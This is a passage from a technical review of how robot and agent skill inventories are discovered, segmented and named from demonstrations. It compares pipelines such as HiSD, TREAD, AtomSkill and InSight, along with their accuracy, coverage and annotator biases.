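This method is fragile because a single wrong label can hide a repeated sequence. If the first stage had produced 1 2 3 1 4 3, no pair would occur twice and Sequitur would find nothing. In one crafting task in Craftax, a simplified 2D game inspired by Minecraft, every recording followed the same order of skills. Correct labels therefore gave one structure for all 500 recordings, while HiSD's labels gave 36. In Minecraft itself, HiSD produced a different structure for each of 500 recordings, while labels based on the game's state gave 151.

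The segments were also far from exact in Minecraft. With 14 categories, the average overlap between HiSD's skills and the game-state labels was 33%. Two older methods reached 8% and 5%, even though they also received the recorded actions and the correct order of the steps. Walking towards a tree looks much like walking towards a stone, so images alone often can't show what the player intends.

Video alone is also not enough to build an executor. Harvey and colleagues had to add the recorded actions back to train a policy for each skill.

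### Where the names come from

Several of these papers show skills with readable names, but the discovery algorithm usually did not produce those names. The names in HiSD's diagrams come from a program that tracked events such as a new item in the player's inventory. The researchers matched each numbered skill to the label it overlapped with most consistently. For a new video without event records, HiSD would return only numbered skills, without names.

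The same is true of the computer-use method in *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining*. It cuts recordings where the actions change sharply, summarises each segment by the average and spread of its action features, then groups similar segments. In five of the eight groups, at least 95% of segments shared one of the dataset's existing skill labels. One group matched "data_transfer" and contained clicking, copying and pasting. The groups matched to "send_message" and "review_content" were less consistent, and included ordinary clicking, typing and scrolling from several skills.

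These summaries ignore the order of actions, so copying before pasting can look identical to pasting before copying, even though only the first transfers anything. A group can therefore have a sensible name but lack the information an executor needs.

*HiSkill* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) could name skills more directly because its agents act through text. The method turns each recorded action into a template by replacing specific objects with slots, so "take apple from table" might become "take [object] from [place]". It then searches successful recordings for frequent sequences of templates and makes each sequence a skill. It also uses failed recordings to help work out which skills or actions to try when the agent gets stuck.

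| Method | Information besides the observations | Source of the names, if any |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | Actions and one instruction per recording | Words in the instructions that led to each code |
| LAST | Named actions, the goal, and GPT-4's cuts and descriptions | Researchers who looked at examples |
| BooST | Actions and one instruction per recording | None |
| LOKI | Actions and one task label per recording | Comparison with the dataset's known subtasks |
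| HiSD | Maximum number of skills | Labels based on the state of the game |
| SKILL.md mining | Actions | Comparison with the dataset's skill labels |
| HiSkill | Text actions, and whether each attempt succeeded | A language model |

In HiSkill, a language model improves the names and descriptions of skills only after the skills exist, and it cannot change their steps. A poor name can still affect what the agent does, because Hao and colleagues select skills for a new task partly by comparing each skill's text with the task description. A useful skill with a misleading name might never reach the instructor, although the instructor can write its own action if none of the retrieved skills fits.

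## How do vision-language models cut and name demonstrations?

A vision-language model can cut and name a demonstration from its video, so it needs neither the workers' instructions that (SL)³ learned from nor the named actions that LAST gave to GPT-4. Few of the pipelines from 2025 and 2026 use one model to do both in a single step. Some find the cuts from the robot's sensor data and use the model only to name the segments. Others have the model name the steps first and then give each step's start and end times.

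### Cutting by sensor, naming by model

*Learning Semantic Atomic Skills for Multi-Task Robotic Manipulation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AtomSkill, a method that starts a new segment whenever the gripper opens or closes, like the program that made the grip list. For each segment, a vision-language model receives the task instruction and the segment's images, then writes a description, such as "grasp the rubbish", and a short label, such as "grasp". Unlike the grip list's program, this model could see a robot slicing a tomato, but it would write only one label for everything between picking up the knife and putting it down.

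*Decompose and Recompose* (2026) also cuts demonstrations where the arm's joints almost stop moving. Its model labels each segment with a verb followed by one or two objects, but the verb has to be "Grasp" if the gripper closes during the segment and "Release" if it opens. This rule prevents the model from calling a grasp a push. However, if a robot pours from a cup and lets go of it without pausing, the label covers only the release.

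Lu and Pan (2026), in *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*, use more of the sensors. Their program measures the speed of each arm and of the robot's base along several axes, and marks a possible cut where a movement starts, stops or reverses. It joins very short pieces to their neighbours. GPT-5.5 then describes each piece, using images from the head and both wrists, the gripper events and its own previous description. Finally, the program merges neighbouring pieces with compatible descriptions, so an unnecessary cut does less harm than a missing one. It merges each arm's pieces separately, which allows one hand to be labelled as holding a bowl while the other has a different label.

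In two other pipelines, a model corrects cuts made from sensor data. In *Grounded in Time* (2026), rules based on the robot's state make the first cuts, and Qwen3-VL-32B names each segment and adjusts its boundaries. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) combines evenly spaced timestamps with those at which the robot's actions or state change, then refines the boundaries using the images around them. A final check tests the order and coherence of the steps. Annotations that fail get one automatic revision, and a person handles any problems that remain.

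DeMiAn, the method in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, mostly avoids cutting. Its segments come from the dataset's own records, which might already list a range of frames as "open the drawer". Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B looks at up to ten frames and writes four captions of at most two sentences each:

- how the hand or gripper moves
- what is in the scene and where
- the arm's posture and what it is touching
- what the segment contributes to the task

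Each caption takes a separate request. The prompt includes the labels of neighbouring segments, so a mistake in the original records could affect several new captions.

### Naming first, then finding the times

In *Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) need skill labels for a robot policy made of many small networks, called experts. Only a few experts run at a time, and the current skill helps determine which ones. To get the labels, they first drop most of the frames from each video, which reduces computation and removes jitter. A vision-language model lists the skills in the shortened video as verb-noun pairs, such as "pick up" and "red cup", then estimates when each skill starts and ends. They train a small predictor on these labels so that the vision-language model doesn't have to run on the robot.

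In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues present TREAD, a method in which Gemini 2.5 Pro names the steps of a demonstration before it sees the video. The model first receives the original instruction and the first frame, and writes a plan. It needs the frame because putting a bowl in a drawer, for example, takes an extra step if the drawer is closed. In a second request, the model receives the video and the plan, and gives the start and end of each step in seconds. Kuramshin and colleagues first tried to get the segments with a single request, but the results were poor. The two requests turned 82 tasks into 146 subtasks.

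A plan written from the first frame describes what should happen and, like the ordered lists in *Cortex*, has no step for recovering from a mistake. The names also depend on what the model recognizes. In one printed example, the instruction mentions a chocolate pudding, but it appears as "the small rectangular object" in four of the eight steps.

LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, includes a tool that works the other way round, describing the video before listing any steps. Hugging Face's *Annotation Pipeline*, the tool's documentation, sets out the procedure:

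1. The program takes a frame every half second and arranges the frames in grids, with the time printed in the corner of each.
2. A model, by default Qwen3.6-27B, describes only what it sees, without guessing the task.
3. The model receives this description with the frames and splits the recording into at most eight subtasks. The prompt says that a new event begins when, for example, the robot takes hold of an object, releases it or moves a lid.
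4. If the user chooses, the model looks at each segment again beside its neighbours and corrects the label.
5. The program joins the segments so that every frame belongs to exactly one.

The fourth step can't move a boundary, so if a segment contains parts of two actions, the model can only try to find a better name for the mixture. The fifth has a similar drawback, since a pause or a fumble has to become part of some subtask. The tool's validator checks things like timestamps and file format, so a recording could pass even if every subtask label were false.

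### From free wording to a closed list

Several of these pipelines don't produce a closed list of labels. The model used by Deng and colleagues has no set of permitted labels, so it could call one action "pick up, red cup" in one recording and "grasp, red mug" in the next. DeMiAn and the LeRobot tool also keep free text. TREAD deliberately adds more wordings, using a third request to turn "pick up the blue coffee mug" into sentences such as "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop". Varied sentences are useful for training an executor, as in MiniRTS, but an instructor that chooses from a list needs someone to fix the set of labels.

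The most direct way is to put the list of verbs in the prompt. In *Physical Words* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues chose 16 verbs for PhysWord, ranging from "approach" and "pick" to "strike" and "handover". GPT then cut and labelled about 7,000 hours of robot and human-hand recordings, treating the left and right hands separately. The prompt in *AtomVLA* (2026) also requires a standard vocabulary, and segments that leave no gaps and don't overlap.

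A list of verbs also needs a rule for how much behaviour each verb covers. *From Foundation to Application* pairs its 18 verb categories with a rule that grasping, carrying and releasing one object form a single subtask. A new subtask starts only when the object or the type of action changes, or when a long pause marks a new goal. AtomSkill would split the same movement into at least two skills. The rule also leaves object names open, so only the verb in each label comes from a fixed list.

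A fixed list can also lead to wrong labels when none of its verbs fits the behaviour. Liu and colleagues used a list of 16 verbs, none of which means doing nothing, and found that when people tapped their fingers on the table during a pause, GPT sometimes labelled it "click", although there was no button.

Lu and Pan let the model choose its own verbs, then use a program to sort them into eight classes: approach, grasp, hold, release, retract, contact, tool use and idle. "Reach", "hover" and "extend" all become "approach". The sorting was needed because the model's verbs were unstable. When Lu and Pan ran GPT-5.5 three times on identical inputs from five recordings, all three runs agreed on the left arm's verb in 63% of pieces and on the right arm's in 70%. They agreed on the object more often, in 90% of pieces for the left arm and 86% for the right. But merging verbs loses detail, since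 the eight classes mostly describe how a hand meets an object and include little about why.

Grouping by similarity is a third option. AtomSkill trains a codebook with a fixed number of codes, like LISA's, and adds a loss that draws segments together if they share both a code and a verbal label, so words partly shape the codes. The component that selects the next code receives the short label, and the executor receives the description. *Uni-Skill* (2026) instead arranges its labels in a four-level tree, from broad verb classes down to individual recorded examples. A designer could take a short list of labels from the top of the tree or a longer one from further down.

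It would be simpler if the model kept its own list of skills consistent while it watched. *Video2Skill* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models on this. Each model watched a series of videos and, for every event, either reused a skill it had already named or added a new one. The researchers had sorted the events into 48 classes hidden from the models, and they scored the names by comparing events in pairs. Precision is the share of pairs with the same name that belonged to the same class, so it is low when a model merges different skills. Recall is the share of pairs from the same class that received the same name, so it is low when a model gives one skill several names.

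Depending on the procedure, most models either wrote entries too broad for an executor to act on or added a new entry for almost every event. On kitchen videos, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made the first mistake when it watched and updated the list in one step, with a precision of 9.2% and a recall of 53.8%. It made the second when it described the events without seeing the list and then sorted the descriptions, which raised precision to 48.0% but lowered recall to 2.4%.

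Training helped with the grouping but not with recognizing new skills. One trained model produced only 21 or 22 skills for videos containing 46 classes. Of the eleven classes missing from its training data, it found events from nine or ten, depending on the training method, but gave at most one of them a new name when it first appeared. The largest model tested had 38 billion parameters, so the best commercial models may do better.

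| Pipeline | What makes the cuts | When the model chooses names | Final vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomSkill | Gripper opening or closing | After the cuts | Short labels and a fixed number of codes |
| Deng and colleagues | The model | Before the cuts | Open pairs of verb and noun |
| TREAD | The model | Before it sees the video | Open, with added paraphrases |
| DeMiAn | The dataset's records | After the cuts | Open, four captions per segment |
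| LeRobot | The model, following rules about events | With the cuts, after a general description | Open |
| Lu and Pan | Movement and gripper signals | After the first cuts | Eight classes of action |
| PhysWord | The model | With the cuts | 16 verbs |

### Measuring boundaries and names separately

A model can name a segment correctly but get its boundaries wrong, or the reverse, so *Temporal and Semantic Evaluation Metrics for Foundation Models in Post-Hoc Analysis* (Salfity, Wanna and colleagues, 2024) scores names and boundaries separately. For boundaries, it compares each model segment with each reference segment it overlaps, and divides the time the two share by the total time they span. This ratio, called intersection over union, equals 1 when the boundaries are identical. For names, a language encoder turns both descriptions into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between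 them. Each final score is an average that gives longer overlaps more weight.

They tested this on 200 recordings of a simulated arm, 50 for each of four tasks, such as opening a door and stacking cubes. A program had controlled the arm step by step, which supplied the reference. These are GPT-4V's scores, averaged over the four tasks:

| What GPT-4V received | Boundaries | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and commands as text, plus an example | 0.86 | 0.80 |
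| Positions and commands as text | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Images, plus an example | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Images | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Nothing (random cuts and names) | 0.36 | 0.22 |

GPT-4V cut demonstrations no better than chance when it had only images. When it worked from text, giving it an example improved its names for the segments far more than its cuts, probably because the example showed the researchers' wording. A score that compares sentences gives a correct description a lower mark if its wording differs from theirs.

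Tests of *RoboAnnotatorX*, a 2025 model trained to describe robot videos, show how much wording can affect a score. Other language models marked 63.1% of its answers as correct when comparing them with reference texts, while people who judged the answers against the video accepted 68.8%. GPT-4o scored 33.1% and 36.1%, respectively. These figures combine questions about objects, positions, actions and times, so they don't distinguish naming errors from boundary errors.

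GPT-4V's better results with text suggest that a labeller should have the robot's movement data. Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata (2025) tested this on 22 simulated recordings in *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations*. Proprioception here means the angles of the arm's joints and the position of its gripper. GPT-4V captioned one frame in every 20, and a program cut the recording wherever the similarity between neighbouring captions fell below a set threshold.

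With the movement data, the captions included directions such as "downward" and identified which of four compartments received the box. The program also made more cuts, many of them where the gripper opened or closed. Suzuki and colleagues judged these cuts more accurate but did not score them against reference boundaries, so the evidence that movement data helps is stronger for the captions than for the cuts. They also found that a change in the captions' sentence structure could cause a false cut, which is a risk for any method that finds boundaries by comparing captions.

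### How accurate are current models?

By 2026, models were much better at both cutting and naming. In *RoboChrono* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), people marked the start and end of every action in 1,816 recordings, mostly of robots. The resulting test has 34,713 questions of seven kinds, two of which correspond to naming and cutting. For naming, the model chooses the current action from four options. For cutting, it is given an action's name and has to say when the action happened. Its answer counts as correct if the intersection over union with the human interval is at least 0.5.

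| Model | Names the current action | Finds when an action happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.4% | 72.1% |
| RynnBrain1.1-122B-A10B | 75.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.9% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 68.4% | 41.8% |

The timing threshold is generous. For a four-second action, an answer of the right length can be 1.3 seconds late and still pass. The two columns are not directly comparable, though, because guessing gives 25% on the naming questions.

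A further test gives better evidence that models depend on the video more for timing actions than for naming them. Wu and colleagues removed the images and asked five open models the same questions. Accuracy on current actions fell from 62.6% to 40.5%, still well above chance, while accuracy on times fell from 30.4% to 7.6%. A model can often guess a plausible name without the images, so sensible labels are weak evidence that they belong to the right moments.

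These results support taking the cuts from another source when the model is weak at timing. *Grounded in Time* and DeMiAn, which use the last two models in the table, get their initial segments from sensor rules and from existing records.

When a system uses sensor data to divide demonstrations, its labels can be less reliable than its divisions. Lu and Pan had nine people review labels for 87 recordings of 29 tasks. The reviewers accepted 90.5% of the time divisions they could judge and 78.7% of the labels for the arms. For folding clothes, they accepted 96.2% of the divisions but 66.0% of the labels, since cloth stays in contact with both hands and several descriptions can seem right. The test was lenient because it asked whether the result was "fair", not whether it matched a reference. The three reviewers with annotation experience accepted fewer divisions and fewer labels than the other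 six.

Names are easier to get right when there are few to choose from. Liu and colleagues compared GPT's labels with human ones for 500 randomly chosen examples and found that 95% were correct. They report no separate score for the boundaries, so the 95% figure doesn't show whether the demonstrations were cut in the right places.

### The right name on the wrong segment

Salfity and colleagues print one recording in which GPT-4V, working from text with an example, gave every segment a suitable name but missed a boundary. The robot was stacking cube A on cube B. With the labels shortened, the middle of the recording looks like this:

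| Steps | Reference | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| 26–39 | lift A | lift A |
| 40–48 | align A with B | align A with B |
| 49–54 | lower A onto B | align A with B |
| 55–58 | release A | release A |

Salfity and colleagues calculate that the two "align" segments have an intersection over union of 8/14, or 0.57. The whole recording still scores 0.87 for boundaries and 0.98 for names, although one of its eight skills is missing.

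Suppose we train an executor on many recordings with this mistake. Of the 15 steps labelled "align", six lower the cube, so the executor learns to move cube A above cube B and then put it down. This causes no trouble in the original task, because the next instruction is to let go. But if another task requires the cube to stay in the air while a camera checks its position, "align" will still put it down. The inventory also has no separate instruction for lowering the cube.

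Suppose the labeller makes the mistake in only half the recordings. When cube A is directly above cube B, half the examples of "align" continue downwards and half stop. An executor that imitates them will do each about half the time. If the instructor has learned to follow "align" with "release", as in the faulty recordings, the robot will sometimes drop the cube from the air.

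## Which behaviours does each kind of inventory cover?

An inventory may lack a wording that people use, a behaviour that its source recordings show, or a job that people want done. The kitchen lists have all three gaps. The job list contains "rinse the mug" but not "wash the cup", although the robot can do what both phrases describe. The grip list has no entry for slicing, which one recording shows. Neither list covers mopping the floor, because no recording shows it.

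These gaps need separate measures. Coverage of wordings is the share of people's orders that appear on the list word for word. Coverage of demonstrated behaviours is the share of recorded segments that at least one entry describes. Coverage of demand is the share of desired jobs that an instructor could get done using the listed entries, singly or in sequence.

### Counting the MiniRTS orders

Hu and colleagues published the 100 most common MiniRTS orders and how often each was used. These 100 orders account for 9,822 of the 76,045 uses (12.9%), so a list of them would match about one order in eight word for word.

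The counts for the other 400 entries on the longest list are unpublished, but each was used at most 41 times, the count for the hundredth entry. Together they add at most 400 × 41 = 16,400 uses, so the whole list of 500 matches at most 26,222 orders, or 34.5%. The true share is probably well below that, since the counts were still falling at the hundredth entry. We calculated both percentages ourselves.

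A much longer list would still have missed many orders. Outside the top 100, players typed 66,223 orders in 50,569 different wordings. There were only 15,654 more orders than wordings, so at most 15,654 wordings were used more than once. At least 34,915 orders, or 46% of the full dataset, therefore had a wording that occurred only once.

The list also contains many versions of the same order. The four workshop entries account for 769 uses, and four entries for building a stable account for another 485. Mining has 21 entries, including "All peasants mine", "Have all peasants mine" and "Mine with all peasants". None of the 100 entries is an order to scout or to train a spearman or a swordsman. Such orders may appear further down the list, but if a designer stopped at 100, the instructor could not give them.

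### When a lost wording matters

Losing a wording does no harm if another entry has the same meaning. Hu and colleagues also printed 50 randomly chosen orders, which allow a rough check. Three match one of the top 100 word for word, and by our reading about seven more have a close equivalent there, which raises the share covered from 6% to about 20%. Fifty orders are too few for a precise estimate, but the table shows what kinds of detail disappear.

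| Order typed by a player | Nearest of the 100 entries | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Make two more workers" | "Make 2 more peasants" | Nothing |
| "Use cavalry to attack enemey" | "Attack enemy" | Which units attack |
| "Build barrack in between south pass at new town" | "Build barrack" | The place |
| "If attacked retreat south" | "Retreat" | The condition and the direction |
| "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" | "Send all peasants to mine" | The exception |
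| "Explore and find miners" | None | The whole order |

An instructor can make up for some of these losses by timing its orders. It can split "Attack archers, then peasants" into "Attack archers" and, later, "Attack peasants". It can also wait for an attack before ordering a retreat, which makes up for the lost condition but not the lost direction of retreat. But the executor no longer receives the plan in advance, so the instructor has to detect each change in time.

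The timing of an instruction can't specify a place or an exception. An instructor who repeats "Build barrack" can't ask for the barrack to go in the pass, though the executor might choose that spot by itself. Orders that coordinate several units, such as sending a catapult to attack a tower with a dragon to protect it, are also hard to replace.

### What induction leaves out

An induced inventory avoids the duplicate workshops if it groups segments by what happens in them. But it can contain only behaviour that someone or something demonstrated. A person writing a list can include "mop the floor" before any robot can do it, so engineers can see what they still have to build. If the recordings contain no mopping, the algorithm's inventory will leave it out, and engineers will have no sign that anything is missing.

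Rare behaviours can also disappear after they have been demonstrated. Fu and colleagues cap the number of skills in LAST as a simple substitute for measuring how complex the skills are, and LAST also removes rarely used codes. Both steps favour common behaviour. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the recordings briefly, but a behaviour may be rare because it is hard to demonstrate or because nobody asked the operators for it. Cutting and washing are among the rare skills that the RoboAtom annotator leaves out.

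Which skills survive can also depend on chance. Fu and colleagues ran LAST three times with different random seeds and found five skills that appeared in every run. One of these, named "take from open receptacle", included taking a potato from a sink. A broad skill like this can cover many objects with one entry. An executor that received only the code would have to guess which object to take, but LAST's executor also receives the goal, which can specify the object.

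### What people want robots to do

For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people what they wanted a robot to do, because how often an activity appears in a dataset is a poor measure of demand. They collected activities from time-use surveys and the titles of how-to articles on WikiHow, then had 1,461 people in the United States rate how much they wanted a robot to do them, from 1 to 10. Each of the 2,090 activities received 50 ratings.

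The average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games lowest. The activities included around 200 kinds of cleaning and more than 200 kinds of cooking. Li and colleagues built their benchmark from the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from an earlier version.

Shridhar and colleagues' ALFRED is counted as having seven activities, compared with BEHAVIOR-1K's 1,000. This overstates the difference somewhat, because ALFRED's seven are templates that can be filled with 58 kinds of object and 26 kinds of receptacle or surface, in 120 rooms. But none of those choices adds a new kind of job, such as scrubbing a floor.

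Before running the survey, Li and colleagues removed activities that their simulator or task-definition language could not handle, including steaming clothes, anything that takes more than a day, and anything involving other people or live animals. The survey therefore didn't measure how much people want a robot to feed the cat or help someone out of bed. Only 5.74% of respondents reported a disability, and Li and colleagues suggest separate surveys of disabled and elderly people, who are often expected to benefit most from robots.

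An inventory can cover a thousand activities with fewer than a thousand entries, because activities can share them. Many cleaning jobs, for instance, could use the same entries for fetching a cloth, wetting it and wiping a surface. How much of the demand an inventory covers therefore depends on how well its entries combine, and one missing entry can block many jobs. Without "wipe", an agent using the grip list could bring a cloth to the table, the bath or the window, but could not clean any of them.

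### Does relabelling widen coverage?

Relabelling adds new descriptions to old recordings, so it can most directly increase the range of wordings a dataset covers. Robot datasets often need this. Vision-language-action models turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements, and fewer than 2% of the instructions in their datasets have unique wording, according to *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026). MiniRTS, by contrast, has two distinct wordings for every three orders.

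Counting distinct instructions can still mislead. Language-Table, the block-pushing dataset, has ten times as many distinct instructions as Bridge, another robot dataset, but fewer distinct words. People can describe pushing a few blocks around in thousands of ways. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) therefore measures vocabulary with an h-index, the largest number h such that h words each appear at least h times. A dataset scores well only if it has many different words and each of them appears often.

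*Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes DIAL, an early test of relabelling on 80,000 recordings of a kitchen robot. The robot's operators had followed 551 fixed commands. Crowdworkers wrote two new descriptions for each of 2,800 recordings, and the researchers used these to train CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches images. CLIP then compared the first and last frames of every recording with 18,719 candidate sentences, some written by crowdworkers and others by GPT-3.

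Xiao and colleagues tested the robot on 60 instructions that appeared in none of the training labels. It succeeded 42.5% of the time when it learned from the original commands and the crowdworkers' descriptions, and 60.0% when it also learned from CLIP's labels. The gain depended on matching the labels to the images. When GPT-3 generated replacement instructions without access to the recordings, success fell to 30.0%.

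Adding more labels could also hurt, because CLIP's later choices were less accurate:

| Labels kept for each recording | Labels added | Accurate labels | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best match | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| The ten best matches | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Those with a probability of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Those with a probability of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
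| Those with a probability of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

Most of the improvement came from instructions about position, such as picking up the can on the left, where success rose from 46% to 68%. The recordings already showed the robot picking up cans on the left, but the original commands did not mention the cans' position. For skills outside the original commands, such as moving an object away from the others, success rose from 15.4% to 30.8%, or from two to four successes in thirteen attempts, which is weak evidence for new behaviour. Xiao and colleagues say DIAL sometimes failed, especially on tasks that might need new movements.

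Cutting recordings into smaller pieces can also help because the robot may be able to use a piece where it could not use the whole. Kuramshin and colleagues tested this by giving two robot policies, Octo and π0-FAST, familiar instructions in rooms where they had never practised them. On tasks with two goals, training on TREAD's shorter segments and new wordings raised the share of attempts in which Octo achieved one goal from 13% to 43%. For π0-FAST, the share rose from 73% to 82%. But neither policy achieved both goals after this training, although π0-FAST had done so in 7% of attempts before it.

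The extra wordings did not always help either. On single-goal tasks with reworded instructions, π0-FAST went from 47% to 77% with the shorter segments alone, but only to 67% when the researchers also varied the wording. The margins of error are wide, so this 10-point difference may be due to chance.

### Labels for what the robot could have done

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond relabelling by adding behaviour that the robot had not carried out, to prevent a policy from ignoring its instructions. If the robot turns right in every recording made at a certain junction, the policy can learn to turn right from the image alone, regardless of the instruction.

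For their navigation robot, they cut recordings at the points where its heading changed quickly and labelled each piece with one of six simple commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward". They trained a small policy to carry out these commands. At each cut, a vision-language model suggested something else the robot could have done and the matching command. The small policy then produced the movements for this alternative ending.

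They explain why this should help with a formula from information theory. If m is the full instruction, c is the simple command and o is the observation, then:

information that m gives about the action, once o is known ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | m, o)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. At a junction where the robot always turns right, H(c | o) is zero, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the instruction matters. If CAST adds an equal number of left turns, H(c | o) rises to one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. H(c | m, o) is zero if "go to the door" always means left and "go down the hallway" always means right. The instruction then provides at least one bit of information, and the policy has to use it to predict the turn.

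In tests with 27 instructions in three environments, the added data roughly doubled the success rate. This is good evidence that new endings can widen the range of instructions a robot follows in a familiar place. But CAST builds these endings from movements that the small policy learned from the recordings, so it can add a left turn where the robot only turned right, but can't teach a wheeled robot to open the door.

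Data other than robot recordings can also widen the range of wording a model can follow. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a robot model trained on robot recordings together with general images and text. The general data raised success on instructions with unfamiliar concepts, such as putting "the animal with tentacles" into a carton, from 40% to 77.1%. The robot could already put things into a carton, and the images and text helped it identify the object described. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses only the original demonstrations. Its method extracts the meaning of an instruction separately from the current camera image, then relearns how that meaning maps to actions.

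### Adding an entry when one is missing

If nobody has demonstrated a behaviour, the robot has to acquire it somehow. Wang, Osterberg and colleagues (2026), in *InSight*, let a robot practise the missing skill and then add it to its inventory:

1. A vision-language model plans the requested task as a series of short skills and marks any that are not on the current list.
2. The executor carries out the skills it knows. For a missing skill, the model chooses one direction or axis of rotation and a distance or angle, and a simple controller makes that movement.
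3. The model compares images from before and after the attempt to judge whether the whole task succeeded.
4. The researchers add the new skill's segments from successful attempts to the training data and retrain the executor.

In one experiment, the robot started with 50 human demonstrations of picking up and placing a bottle. It then had to twist off the cap and pour out the contents, which no demonstration showed. Wang and colleagues collected 20 successful examples of each new action. Twisting took 23 attempts and about 40 minutes, and pouring took 31 attempts and about 85 minutes. After retraining, the robot succeeded at twisting in 92% of trials and at pouring in 96%. It completed a 14-step task combining the two in 80% of trials, and performed as well as before on its original tasks.

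Other skills took much more practice. To learn to flip a toy block in simulation, the robot needed 479 attempts to collect 246 successful rotations. It then flipped the block 75% of the time, compared with 80% for a policy trained on human demonstrations.

InSight adds skills in response to users' requests, so its inventory grows to cover what users ask for. Inventories like MobiAgent's, where new recordings are sorted into existing groups, cannot grow this way. But each new skill in InSight has to be a movement along or around a single axis. Tilting a bottle and tilting it back count as two skills, and InSight cannot learn a movement that curves and turns at once, such as stirring while scraping the side of a pan, unless the model can break it into single-axis movements. A person also has to reset the scene between attempts.

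The method can add a skill only after the model identifies it as missing. If the model gives a known movement a new name, the robot might spend an hour practising something it can already do, and the list would gain a duplicate like "Make a workshop". If the model uses a name already on the list for a movement the robot has never made, the plan will appear to have no gap, and the executor will attempt the wrong movement.

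## Which biases come from annotators, tools and models?

Two inventories that cover the same number of behaviours can have different biases, depending on who or what divided the recordings into segments and named them. Researchers have measured some of these biases in experiments. Others are inferences from a dataset's design, because measuring them would require a second dataset made in a different way.

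### Annotators' habits and guideline examples

People who write many examples leave recognizable habits in them. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested the effect of giving a model the identity of the crowdworker who wrote each example, using three English datasets. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, but that increase may be due to chance.

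Models also did worse on questions from unfamiliar writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower when the test questions came from people who had written none of the training questions than when the researchers split the questions at random. Some writers may ask harder questions, so Geva and colleagues ran a further test with the most productive writers. They moved 10% to 30% of one writer's questions into the training data, keeping its size the same. Accuracy on that writer's other questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which is good evidence that the models had needed to learn the writer's habits. On MNLI, which has more writers and over 70 times as many examples as OpenBookQA, accuracy hardly changed.

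Examples in annotation guidelines can lead many workers to use the same wording. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) identified the most common word pattern in the guideline examples for each of 14 language datasets. On average, that pattern appeared in 73% of the guideline examples and about 60% of what workers wrote. To test whether the examples caused this, the researchers had ten graduate students write questions with and without the examples.

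| Subject of the questions | Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| Whom or what a text refers to | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

The sample is small, but both differences are large. The 38% also shows that part of the first pattern comes from the subject, since "how long" is an obvious way to ask about duration.

Neither study involved agents, so their effect sizes may not carry over. A writer's style can hint at the right answer to a question, whereas an instruction has no right answer, but its wording could hint at the room or task if one person described most of the recordings for it. People describing a video also have less to invent than people writing questions, so personal habits probably matter less in ALFRED than in MiniRTS or VirtualHome, where people chose the orders or activities themselves.

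Annotators seem to copy from their guidelines, since five of the examples that Nair and colleagues gave their workers were among the 25 most common labels.

Ranking orders by frequency can add one player's habit to the instruction set. In MiniRTS, 41 uses were enough to reach the top 100, so a player could put an order there by typing it once in each of 41 of the 5,392 games. The top 100 includes "Build 6 peasants", with 52 uses, but no order for five peasants. The six-peasant order may be one player's favourite opening or a strategy that many players shared, and the published counts don't show which.

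### What a game and a planner encourage

Before MiniRTS players worked in pairs, they practised by carrying out a bot's prewritten orders, which probably taught them to think of an order as a short command that names a unit or building. The names in the game also seem to have affected their wording. Most English speakers would say "a barracks", but the building's name in the game is "barrack". Among the top 100 orders, those to build a "barrack" were used 159 times and those to build a "barracks" 64 times.

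The scripted opponents may also have affected what players ordered. One of the six strategies in Hu and colleagues' game attacks with peasants, and two others send a peasant to explore the map. Nine of the top 100 orders are to attack or kill peasants, and together they were used 882 times, compared with 155 for orders to attack dragons and 98 for orders to attack archers. Human opponents might have relied less on peasants, which would have made other targets more common. But both sides need peasants for mining, so players would have attacked some of them anyway.

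Only one of the six strategies adapts to the player's army, so players had little reason to order a bluff. These are all inferences from the design. Testing them would require games against other opponents, or with players who had practised with different orders.

ALFRED's planner had complete information about where every object was and what each action would do, so it never had to search drawers for a fork or pick up something it had dropped. The workers who described ALFRED's videos saw no searching or recovery, so a list made from their sentences would probably lack instructions for either. Even the "Find the [object]" entries in (SL)³ come from recordings of a robot that goes straight to the object.

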